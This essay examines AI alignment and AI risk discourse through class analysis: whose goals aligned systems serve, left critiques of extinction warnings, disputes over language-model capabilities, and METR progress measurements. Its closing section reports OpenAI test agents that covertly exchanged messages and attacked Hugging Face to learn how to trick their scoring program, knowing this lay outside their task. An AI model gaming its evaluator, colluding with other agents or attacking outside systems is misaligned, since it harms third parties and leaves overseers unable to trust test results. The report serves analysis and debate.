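In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) collected definitions of alignment from AI researchers and found that many refer to what "we" want without explaining who "we" are. They distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, meaning whoever builds and controls it, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment if it pursues the goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects.

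The class objection is that even "society" hides a conflict, because employers and workers want opposite things on some of the questions that matter most to them. For example, a hypothetical warehouse needs 600 hours of work on a busy day and 400 on a quiet one, and its managers learn only the evening before which kind to expect. If they post shifts two weeks ahead, they have to staff all five days of the week for a rush, which takes 3,000 hours and costs €45,000 at €15 an hour.

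The owner now buys an AI scheduling system and sets it to ship every order at the lowest wage cost. The system waits until the evening before each shift, then calls in exactly as many people as the orders require. In a week with two busy days and three quiet ones, the warehouse pays €36,000 for 2,400 hours of work.

The system does what the owner asked and saves him €9,000, which his workers lose in pay. Direct alignment would have failed if the system had met its target by marking late parcels as shipped. The workers also have to keep every day free in case the system calls them, so they can't easily take a second job or arrange childcare. The owner may have misjudged his own interest, as the experiment with steadier shifts at Gap suggests. But if he hasn't, a better aligned system is worse for his workers.

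Korinek and Balwit's framework can describe much of this, because it counts harm to people outside a transaction, including lower wages caused by automation, among the effects a socially aligned system has to weigh. In principle the system could weigh them with a social welfare function, a formula that gives each possible outcome one score for society as a whole. Whoever picks the formula has already decided most of the dispute. If it adds up everyone's money, the €9,000 has only changed hands, and the result depends on the values assigned to the unplanned time off and the disruption. If the score depends only on the worst-off person, and that person is one of the packers, the new schedule scores worse than the old one.

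The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can always give a consistent ranking for society and meet a few reasonable conditions, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore do not claim that anyone can find the right formula, and ask only that AI systems respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. Where people disagree, society may choose to leave operators free to choose, as it does when it lets companies compete, or governments may have to resolve the conflict. A Marxist would point out that until a government resolves it, the warehouse owner decides, because he has the software and the right to set the shifts.

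Their chapter is less convincing when it groups a corporation's workers with its shareholders, as people with a clear interest in the company doing well. The packers do want the warehouse to survive, but they may also want a larger share of what it earns. The chapter's warning about altruists is more useful to a Marxist. It argues that a person who sets goals for everyone in good faith becomes a dictator once his idea of what society wants differs from what it actually wants, and that the risk is serious where no democratic process can correct him. The people who write an AI company's principles are in roughly this position.

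Some Marxists reject the technical account altogether. They argue that a few governments and companies already control AI, while the people whose work and data go into the systems have no say. On this view, the problem is political, and better algorithms and ethical codes do not address it. The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar point about technology in general in the 1970s, when he wrote that there were always industrialists behind industrialisation.

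This is right about decisions on what to build and how fast, but wrong about everything a system does once it is running. For example, OpenAI chose to build the agents that broke into Hugging Face without deciding that they should do so.

### Interests that employers and workers share

Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that a class struggle can also end in "the common ruin of the contending classes". Owners and packers both want to stay alive, and Korinek and Balwit give saving lives as an example of a goal that society broadly agrees on. A system that nobody can steer would be useless to both sides, and to a workers' cooperative. Research on direct alignment therefore has some value to every class, including those who gain least from it now.

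A shared interest in survival doesn't settle how much risk to take, or for whose benefit. Humphry Davy's safety lamp of 1815 let miners work by a flame that was less likely to ignite gas. Everyone wanted fewer explosions, but the owners decided how to use the added safety, and they used much of it to get more coal from seams that had been too dangerous to mine. Fatal explosions continued. AI companies could do the same if better alignment methods let them deploy more powerful systems sooner.

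*Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* describes a related dilemma. During the pandemic, video software kept cutting off a professor's head when he used a virtual background, because it failed to recognise a non-white face. Correcting such errors is fair to users, but it also improves the systems police use to watch the same people. Research that makes AI agents follow instructions more faithfully likewise helps whoever gives the instructions.

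The possibility of losing control is also a problem for Feenberg's theory. He notes that the public almost always intervenes after a technology is in use. In Flint, the public intervened late, but the city could still replace its pipes. People who had lost control of a powerful AI system might be unable to regain it, so the public would have to intervene before its release. The public does sometimes intervene before a technology is used. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, and reversed the decision about a week later, after protests.

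### Can a machine help people agree?

AI companies have experimented with letting the public choose some of the ends their models serve. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The company itself decided which of the public's principles to add to the constitution of its commercial models, and it later added one, on respect for disabled people.

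In a more ambitious experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many statements that might express the group's common view. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predictions using a voting rule that compares drafts in pairs. The members rated the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new drafts.

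For comparison, the researchers asked some participants to act as mediators and write statements from the same opinions. Group members preferred the machine's statements more often than not and found them clearer and fairer. Their views also moved closer together. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms rather than simply following the majority. The results were similar when the team repeated the procedure with people chosen to resemble the British population.

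This is a hard case for Habermas's distinction between work and interaction. The participants gave their opinions, read a reply and could object to it, much as he would want, but they never spoke to one another. The machine treated their agreement as a result to bring about. It predicted what they would accept without persuading anyone by argument or checking whether their claims were true.

A statement can win by being vague. Suppose two packers, two managers and a team leader use such a system to discuss shifts. The packers prefer a draft calling for two weeks' notice, the managers prefer one calling for one day's notice, and the team leader prefers a third calling only for shifts to be fair to everyone. The packers and managers all rank the third draft second, so it beats each of the others by three votes to two. With four packers and one manager, the two-week draft would win by four to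 one. The result depends heavily on who takes part, and the researchers, not the participants, chose the groups and the questions.

The people in the experiment were also discussing public policy and had no wages at stake. In the warehouse, the owner could read a statement in favour of two weeks' notice and leave the scheduling system as it was. German law requires an employer with a works council, elected by the staff, to get the council's consent before deciding when shifts begin and end or introducing software that can monitor workers. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. An AI mediator might be quite useful in those negotiations, because the employer could not ignore the result.

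## Is talk of extinction risk an ideology?

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of academics and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Survival seems to be a goal that no class could object to, but critics on the left asked why companies would warn about their own products. They have given four answers, often several at once: the warnings are marketing, they distract from the harm AI already does, they obscure class differences by speaking of "humanity", or they express the fears of one class. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

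### Is fear a sales pitch?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the marketing claim most forcefully in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who fear AI and people who promise miracles from it contribute to the same hype, since both tell the public that the technology is very powerful and inevitable. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender also objects to the name, which she argues refers to no coherent set of technologies. Bender and Hanna's argument relies on a low opinion of what language models can do, but hype can help sell a product whether or not the product works.

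Blix and Glimmer start from the same suspicion. They quote Altman at a venture capital conference in 2023, where he called the best outcome unbelievably good and the bad one "lights out for all of us". Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it works. Weapons makers have even less reason to avoid such claims, because their customers pay for destructive power. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, calls AI an existential risk. He also chaired a US government commission that recommended buying drones and surveillance systems, and he has backed companies that sell them.

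If warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect companies to warn investors and customers but resist rules that cost money. OpenAI's behaviour up to 2025 fits this pattern fairly well. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws, and two months later Altman told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became a leading backer of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose politicians who want strict state rules.

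Anthropic fits this account less well. It opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. It endorsed a California safety law that September, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. But the California law mostly required things Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety plan, and in 2024 the company had pressed for changes that weakened a stricter bill. A cynic could add that rules help whichever company finds them easiest to meet. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used much the same accusation as the left to argue against regulation, saying that Anthropic was seeking "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering.

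Warnings do not seem to have deterred Anthropic's investors, who valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. But companies can also sell AI without stoking fear. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has made huge profits while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses such warnings. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model in 2026 presumably cost it money, though they followed accidents and test failures.

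Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who feared a catastrophe, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. The company later backed down and he kept them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes OpenAI's restrictive agreements as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. If OpenAI had relied on talk of doom to sell its products, it would have had little reason to silence staff who wanted to spread it.

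The critics have a stronger case when they point to who funds safety research. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper from the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety. That figure comes from a 2023 overview, so it is out of date, and it excludes spending by companies and governments. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Blix and Glimmer mention Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who counted AI turning on mankind among the dangers he needed money to fight. He and his colleagues put at least $500 million of stolen money into Anthropic. So some of the same fortunes have paid for research into the danger and for a company that might create it. Such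 donors probably influence which remedies researchers study, and a donor with shares in an AI company has little reason to pay for research into closing that company.

### Does it distract from present harms?

The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* discusses a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. The editors assumed that the two subjects compete for attention.

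In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would sound alike. Participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how serious it would be.

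Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Experiment (2024) | Participants | What AI could cause (scale 1–5) | Likelihood (scale 1–10) | Impact (scale 1–10) |
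|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the first result, +0.18, remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it suggests the opposite of distraction. The fall of 0.42, which would support the critics, just misses significance and did not recur in the larger experiment a few weeks later. Participants in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

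These experiments are good evidence about readers but weak evidence about governments. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of five headlines, not of several years of coverage.

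Loi and colleagues offer some evidence about institutions. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows access, but not that the Senate would otherwise have acted against present harms, and the main AI law that Congress passed in 2025 did deal with one, deepfake pornography. Loi and colleagues also found that in late August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising fewer research posts on social impact than on speculative dangers, though vacancies at two companies at one moment are weak evidence.

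A better test came in 2025, when warnings of catastrophe lost political favour. If those warnings had been drawing attention away from present harms, the harms should then have received more of it. Instead, on his first day in office, President Trump revoked an order of President Biden's that covered both dangerous models and discrimination by algorithms. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Both changes are consistent with the argument in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the side that fears extinction, but they don't prove that the two causes help each other, because both reflected a general turn against regulation. The two causes don't rely on a single source of private money either. In October 2025 ten American foundations promised $500 million for work on making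 AI serve people.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction does harm by attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments* suggests, more simply, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the speed of development then alarmed people. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

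The public may not find extinction very gripping anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction had the least in every demographic group, according to the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. This weakens the distraction claim, though a critic might reply that the companies benefit from a warning that moves nobody to act.

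### Who is "humanity"?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known attack on the word "humanity" in *First Monday* in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven beliefs common in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to calculate how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence to Anglo-American eugenics and argue that the movement centralises power while using words such as "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

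At least one of the seven beliefs has a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Eugenicists also claimed to speak for mankind's future while ranking the people then alive, so it is reasonable to ask whom a new programme for humanity leaves out. But Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything, and using it to explain warnings of extinction raises a particular problem. Torres considers the effective altruists' vision of the future more or less identical to the accelerationists', yet many effective altruists want laws that slow AI down, while accelerationists want none. Anyone analysing whose interests these ideas serve needs to explain that conflict.

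Loi and colleagues make a more precise argument, which they call the illusion of neutrality. Almost everyone opposes human extinction, so making it the priority seems to favour nobody. Longtermists then weigh it by expected value:

expected lives saved = reduction in the risk of extinction × number of lives at stake.

Suppose 10¹⁵ people could live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion then counts as saving a million lives, far more than a hospital that saves 10,000 patients. The formula leaves out dignity, justice and workers' rights, so anyone who accepts it has taken a side, even though the calculation looks impartial. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are personal judgements, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate them.

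This is a strong objection to longtermism but a weaker one to fear of extinction. About 8 billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of killing them all would mean 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues also speculate when they call it comparably plausible that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They admit that the suspected bias against such explanations needs more research.

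AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but it doubts that extinction worries companies much. It reasons that their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes. This argument leaves out the outcomes in between, such as a government banning a model or a court awarding damages.

The word "humanity" does obscure the conflict over how much risk to take. If releasing a model carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, its owner might accept that risk while his office cleaner would not, because only he would profit.

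### Inevitability as fetishism

The American Marxist John Bellamy Foster connects fear of AI with a belief that nobody can stop it. His essay appeared in the May 2026 issue of the socialist magazine Monthly Review, and India's Janata Weekly reprinted it as *The Fetishism of AI*. Foster thinks AI's expansion looks unstoppable because people treat AI as pure computation and the market as a fact of nature. They then see decisions by a few companies and their financiers as the progress of a machine. He borrows the researcher Kate Crawford's term for this outlook, "enchanted determinism". Crawford calls the belief that AI will solve every problem and the fear that it is the greatest peril "metaphysical twins". She thinks both keep people from asking whom the systems serve.

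Foster's argument works well against executives who present the future as inevitable, but less well against people who want to stop those executives. Loi and colleagues, who also complain of determinism, give as a pessimistic example an article by Yudkowsky, who demands in its title that "we" shut AI development down. He could hardly demand that if he thought the development was inevitable. Foster himself reports the demand for a pause with some sympathy, though he thinks social control of AI will require a movement towards socialism.

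Foster also slips into the fetishism he criticises. He predicts that AI systems, driven by capital accumulation and "their own inner technological logic", will consume themselves as they train on their own output. Developers can filter their data or pay people to write more, and whether they do so is the kind of human decision he says fetishism conceals.

### Whose nightmare?

Blix and Glimmer think the marketing theory explains why Altman tells frightening stories about AI, but not why people with nothing to sell believe them. In *Why We Fear AI*, they argue that each class experiences capital's drive for profit differently and so hears a different story.

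Owners and chief executives can experience this drive as their own will, because their position rewards them for acting on it. They are also more likely to use AI on other people than to have it used on them. Workers experience the drive as an outside force that sets the pace of their work and may take away their jobs. A docker or a scriptwriter doesn't need to imagine a machine with alien goals, because management already has a use for the machine that the worker doesn't share.

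Professionals are in between. An AI researcher earns her income and influence from her expertise, but may wonder whether the company will fire her for discussing the risks openly. Google pushed out Gebru and then her colleague Margaret Mitchell over a paper on the dangers of language models. Villarreal says that Blix and Glimmer ultimately trace the fear of AI to this middle group. In this account, professionals and managers believe they deserve their place because they are intelligent, and automation threatens to bring them down to the level of other workers.

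The book's main example is an Amazon warehouse where some people stow goods on shelves and others check recordings of their work. Amazon began automating the checking first because it was easier to automate. Checking takes only part of a stower's skill, since stowers must know the rules and also handle awkward objects quickly. But checking ranks higher because it gives one person power over another. Blix and Glimmer argue that the checking system, not a robot arm, reminds people of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. They write that people near the top of a hierarchy find the thought of being treated like those at the bottom "as scary as the thought of death".

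This would explain why the machine in these stories is so often cleverer than us rather than stronger. Villarreal doubts this psychological explanation. He points to the anxious comments under videos of Boston Dynamics' walking robots, and suspects that people fear any machine whose general abilities someone could use for any purpose. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 also fits badly with a fear centred on professionals. It found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. But Pew asked about AI in general, not extinction, and AI experts may be the last professionals to fear for their status. A fairer test would compare fear of extinction among managers, technicians and manual workers.

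Villarreal also objects that the worry took shape almost twenty years ago among "outcast and socially isolated teenagers" on internet forums such as LessWrong, not among ambitious Silicon Valley professionals. No computer program of that time threatened a professional's job, which supports his objection. The idea is older still, since Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. But the forum writers were not quite as marginal as Villarreal suggests, since the billionaire investor Peter Thiel was already giving money to Yudkowsky's research institute in the 2000s.

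Blix and Glimmer could reply that they are explaining why the fear spread, not who had it first. That would be fair, and a class theory may be more useful for explaining how an idea spreads than how it began. But this reply would not answer Villarreal's most serious complaint, that people who expect AI to escape control have argued for their view at length and the book never takes their arguments seriously.

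### Who gains, and is it true?

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Showing that AI companies gain from talk of extinction, or that anxious professionals spread it, is therefore not evidence either way about whether AI could cause extinction.

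A speaker's interests matter when we have only their word to go on. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A company that likes to sound powerful would warn her 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Its warning raises the odds of danger from 1/9 to 1/9 × 0.9/0.8 = 1/8, so her estimate rises from 10% to about 11%. An employee who would lose money by speaking out might warn her 50% of the time if the danger were real and only 5% if it were not. The employee's warning would raise the estimate from 10% to 53%. The company's interest means its warning is almost no evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. The speaker's interest matters much less when anyone can check the argument or repeat the experiment.

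Critical theorists can answer that a true belief may still be ideological. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss pointed out that people call beliefs ideological because they are mistaken, because they help to keep some people in power, or because of how they arose. In the 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union really did have nuclear weapons, and American politicians and employers still used fear of communism to drive radicals out of trade unions. Blix and Glimmer similarly say that stories about AI can capture something real about life under capitalism and also obscure it. On this view, the 2023 statement could be entirely true and still help its signatories by presenting them as the responsible experts governments should turn to.

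I think this answer succeeds, but it concedes a lot. If a warning can be both ideological and true, calling it ideology is a reason to examine the proposed remedy closely, but not to ignore the warning. A licence that only four companies can afford would protect their market, whereas inspectors with the power to stop any of them would not. A critic who wants inspectors has to take the danger seriously enough to say what they should look for.

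### The critics' own interests

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim argued that Marxists could not apply the critique of ideology only to their opponents, because their own thinking also reflected a social position. In a review the next year, Horkheimer objected that if all thought is ideological, calling an idea ideological no longer identifies anyone's power in particular.

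He had a point, since a small pressure group has less power than a company worth hundreds of billions. But the critics of extinction talk do have interests. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell. AlgorithmWatch depends on grants and argues in its paper that work like its own deserves more attention. Academics who study bias compete with safety researchers for posts and influence, and Marxists have an obvious stake in concluding that capitalism is the real danger. In the essay, Foster sees hope for a more rational approach in China's regulation of AI but says little about what Chinese workers can do if the regulators fail them.

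One way to tell whether people believe a view or just find it convenient is to look at what they have lost, or were prepared to lose, by expressing it. There are examples on both sides. Gebru lost her job over a paper about present harms, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his shares so that he could speak freely about future ones.

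## What do these frames miss about AI systems?

A class analysis of AI has to get the technology's abilities right, because nobody can predict how a machine will affect workers' bargaining power without knowing which jobs it can do. In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that many left-wing intellectuals had convinced themselves the technology was fake, and so had little to say about how to govern it. Garrison Lovely had complained of the same neglect from inside the left two years earlier, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*.

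### The quarrel over autocomplete

Kagan-Kans gives many examples of commentators dismissing AI. The novelist Cory Doctorow called it a "spicy autocomplete machine". *The Nation* compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about two plus three. *The New York Review of Books* wrote that chatbots rearrange fragments of existing text, and the magazine *n+1* wrote that language models process patterns without offering judgement. Will Menaker, a host of the podcast *Chapo Trap House*, answered a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first.

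Kagan-Kans thinks these writers confuse how a model works with how much it can do, and he compares them to people who deny climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how it absorbs heat. The comparison is a good reply to the "just" in "it just predicts the next word". But he handpicked the quotations, so they don't show how common the view is. He also names Bernie Sanders and other politicians as exceptions. Some Marxists still hold the view. In *Beyond the Hype*, written for the American group Socialist Alternative that September, Costello (2026) calls AI "more of a clever marketing term" than an accurate description of a technology.

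Critics can be right both that AI doesn't work and that bosses will replace people with it, though Kagan-Kans also finds this combination absurd. If the translation agency's owner sold the system's drafts uncorrected and clients paid 5 cents a word instead of 7, his 4,000 words a day would bring in €200. The translations would be worse, but after €40 for materials he would keep €160, compared with €60 when he pays a translator. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Hayes starts from the possibility that a technology can remake the world without working particularly well.

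Her guest in that interview, the journalist Brian Merchant, replied at length to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points out that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have stopped data centres, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He credits much of this to left-liberal critics and some to the AI executives who keep announcing that they will automate everyone's job. He also suspects that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate. Aftermath, a games and culture site, repeats his view that most of this conversation serves as advertising.

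Merchant's evidence shows that the left's causes are popular, but it doesn't show whether the left's writers understand the technology. A voter can oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill. Merchant himself, in a discussion hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, declined to call AI useless and said there was little dispute that it can write code.

In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy takes a position between the two. She works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 groups campaigning for AI laws in California. She thinks it makes little political difference whether AI is intelligent, because it is already changing society. But she thinks dismissing AI hurts campaigners, because they can't describe a better future with it after conceding that it is unimportant. She also thinks the left talks too much about corporate power and too little about people's fears for their children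 and relationships, which conservatives such as Steve Bannon address better.

Her approach suits rules on layoffs or hiring software, whose effects people can already see. It is less useful for dangerous capabilities. An official deciding whether a company may run a risky test needs to know whether the AI could break out of it.

### Stochastic parrots

The autocomplete view is a popular version of an argument by the linguist Emily Bender. She published the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, in the paper over which Google pushed out Gebru and Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase describes a model that strings words together according to how likely they are to follow one another, with no reference to what they mean. Much of the paper was about the energy that large models use and the prejudices in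 their training data, and those warnings don't depend on the claim that models work without reference to meaning.

Bender had set out the philosophical part a year earlier with Alexander Koller. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which replies usually follow which messages and begins to answer one of the people. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never come across a stick. On this view, meaning connects words to things outside language, so training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

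Transformer highlights the words "in principle". If no improvement in the models could count against the claim, it is about what "meaning" means. Many people who repeat it think it predicts what the models will be able to do.

Through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a model can learn from something other than text, which contradicts one of the argument's premises. For example, when developers train a model this way to write programs, a computer runs each program and the reward depends on whether it works.

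Suppose a model trained only on text solves a problem in one try out of ten, because most people who wrote about the problem made the same mistake. Pure autocomplete would keep repeating the mistake. Developers then give the model a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with training on raters' preferences, this ideally multiplies the weight of each answer by e^(*r*/*β*). With the penalty *β* at 0.2, the weight of the correct answers grows from 0.1 to 14.8 while the weight of the wrong ones stays at 0.9, so the model is right 94% of the time. It still produces one word after another, but no longer the words people were most likely to write.

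This only partly refutes Bender. Running programs connects a word such as "delete" with what happens in a computer, but it does nothing similar for "hunger". She may be right that the models don't understand what they write, but her argument is a poor guide to which tasks they can complete.

### Did progress stall?

An essay published by *n+1* in autumn 2025 listed translators among the workers threatened with mass unemployment, as its opening on RealClearBooks' *Large Language Muddle* (2025) shows. It also predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's progress, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Kagan-Kans is unfair to mock this as a call to non-action, because the essay urges "a frontal assault" on AI in a passage quoted in *Note (2025-09-25 22:23)* (2025). Doubts about progress also came from outside the left. Newport raised them in *What if AI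 Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* two weeks after GPT-5 came out.

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley. METR times people on programming tasks and estimates how long a task each model can complete half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Released | Length of task, in human working time |
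|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's range is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Even 5 hours would be an improvement on GPT-5's 3 hours.

The statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 looks more impressive than it was. But above half an hour, longer tasks get steadily harder for AI, so his correction doesn't explain away the gains made since the *n+1* essay.

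Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, about a year after the essay appeared, AI also helped settle a mathematical problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. A single result can't show how fast AI is improving, but this one is hard to reconcile with a stall in progress.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its report of 5 November 2026 estimates that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A reader trained in ideology critique would notice that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful,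 and that METR thinks an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

A different set of figures suggests steadier progress. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI puts the gain in its own version of the index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The sources disagree about whether progress sped up, but none of them shows a stall. It is still unclear whether the bubble will burst, and it could burst while the technology keeps improving.

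### Where the sceptics have a point

METR's tests are less messy than most jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and nobody has to work with anyone else. He also objects that METR timed too few people, and that most of them were similar to its own staff.

OpenAI's records of its own research partly support him. According to the same Russian report, in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below what a 12-hour score on METR's tests would suggest. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. Researchers said that the main ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,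 Naam argues from such data that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. However, the 46% completion rate was up from 23% in March, though staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Judgement seems to be the weak point. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training by reward is difficult where success is vague or takes years to confirm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

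Sceptics could also point to firms that buy AI and earn no more than before. These cases are evidence against executives who promise quick returns, but weaker evidence of what AI can do. As Marx would have recognised, once every translation agency has bought the same system, each owner's profit returns to its old level, even though the translators produce twice as much.

### The attack on Hugging Face

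Pasquinelli's theory that machines copy an existing division of labour leaves little room for machines that act on their own. The summary of *The Eye of the Master* on Pasquinelli's website calls the idea that AI may one day become autonomous "pure fantasy". The same sentence mentions sentience, which nobody has shown in any AI. But an AI can be autonomous in a more practical sense, by carrying out long projects that nobody asked for.

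In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and a program was to score their results. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A fault in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to trick the scoring program. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They joined in although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

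Profit explains a good deal about the setting. OpenAI sells agents in competition with other companies, so it has reason to build persistent ones and test them quickly. A class account also helps explain how the public learned about the attack. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's reliance on good relations with AI companies affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh those relations.

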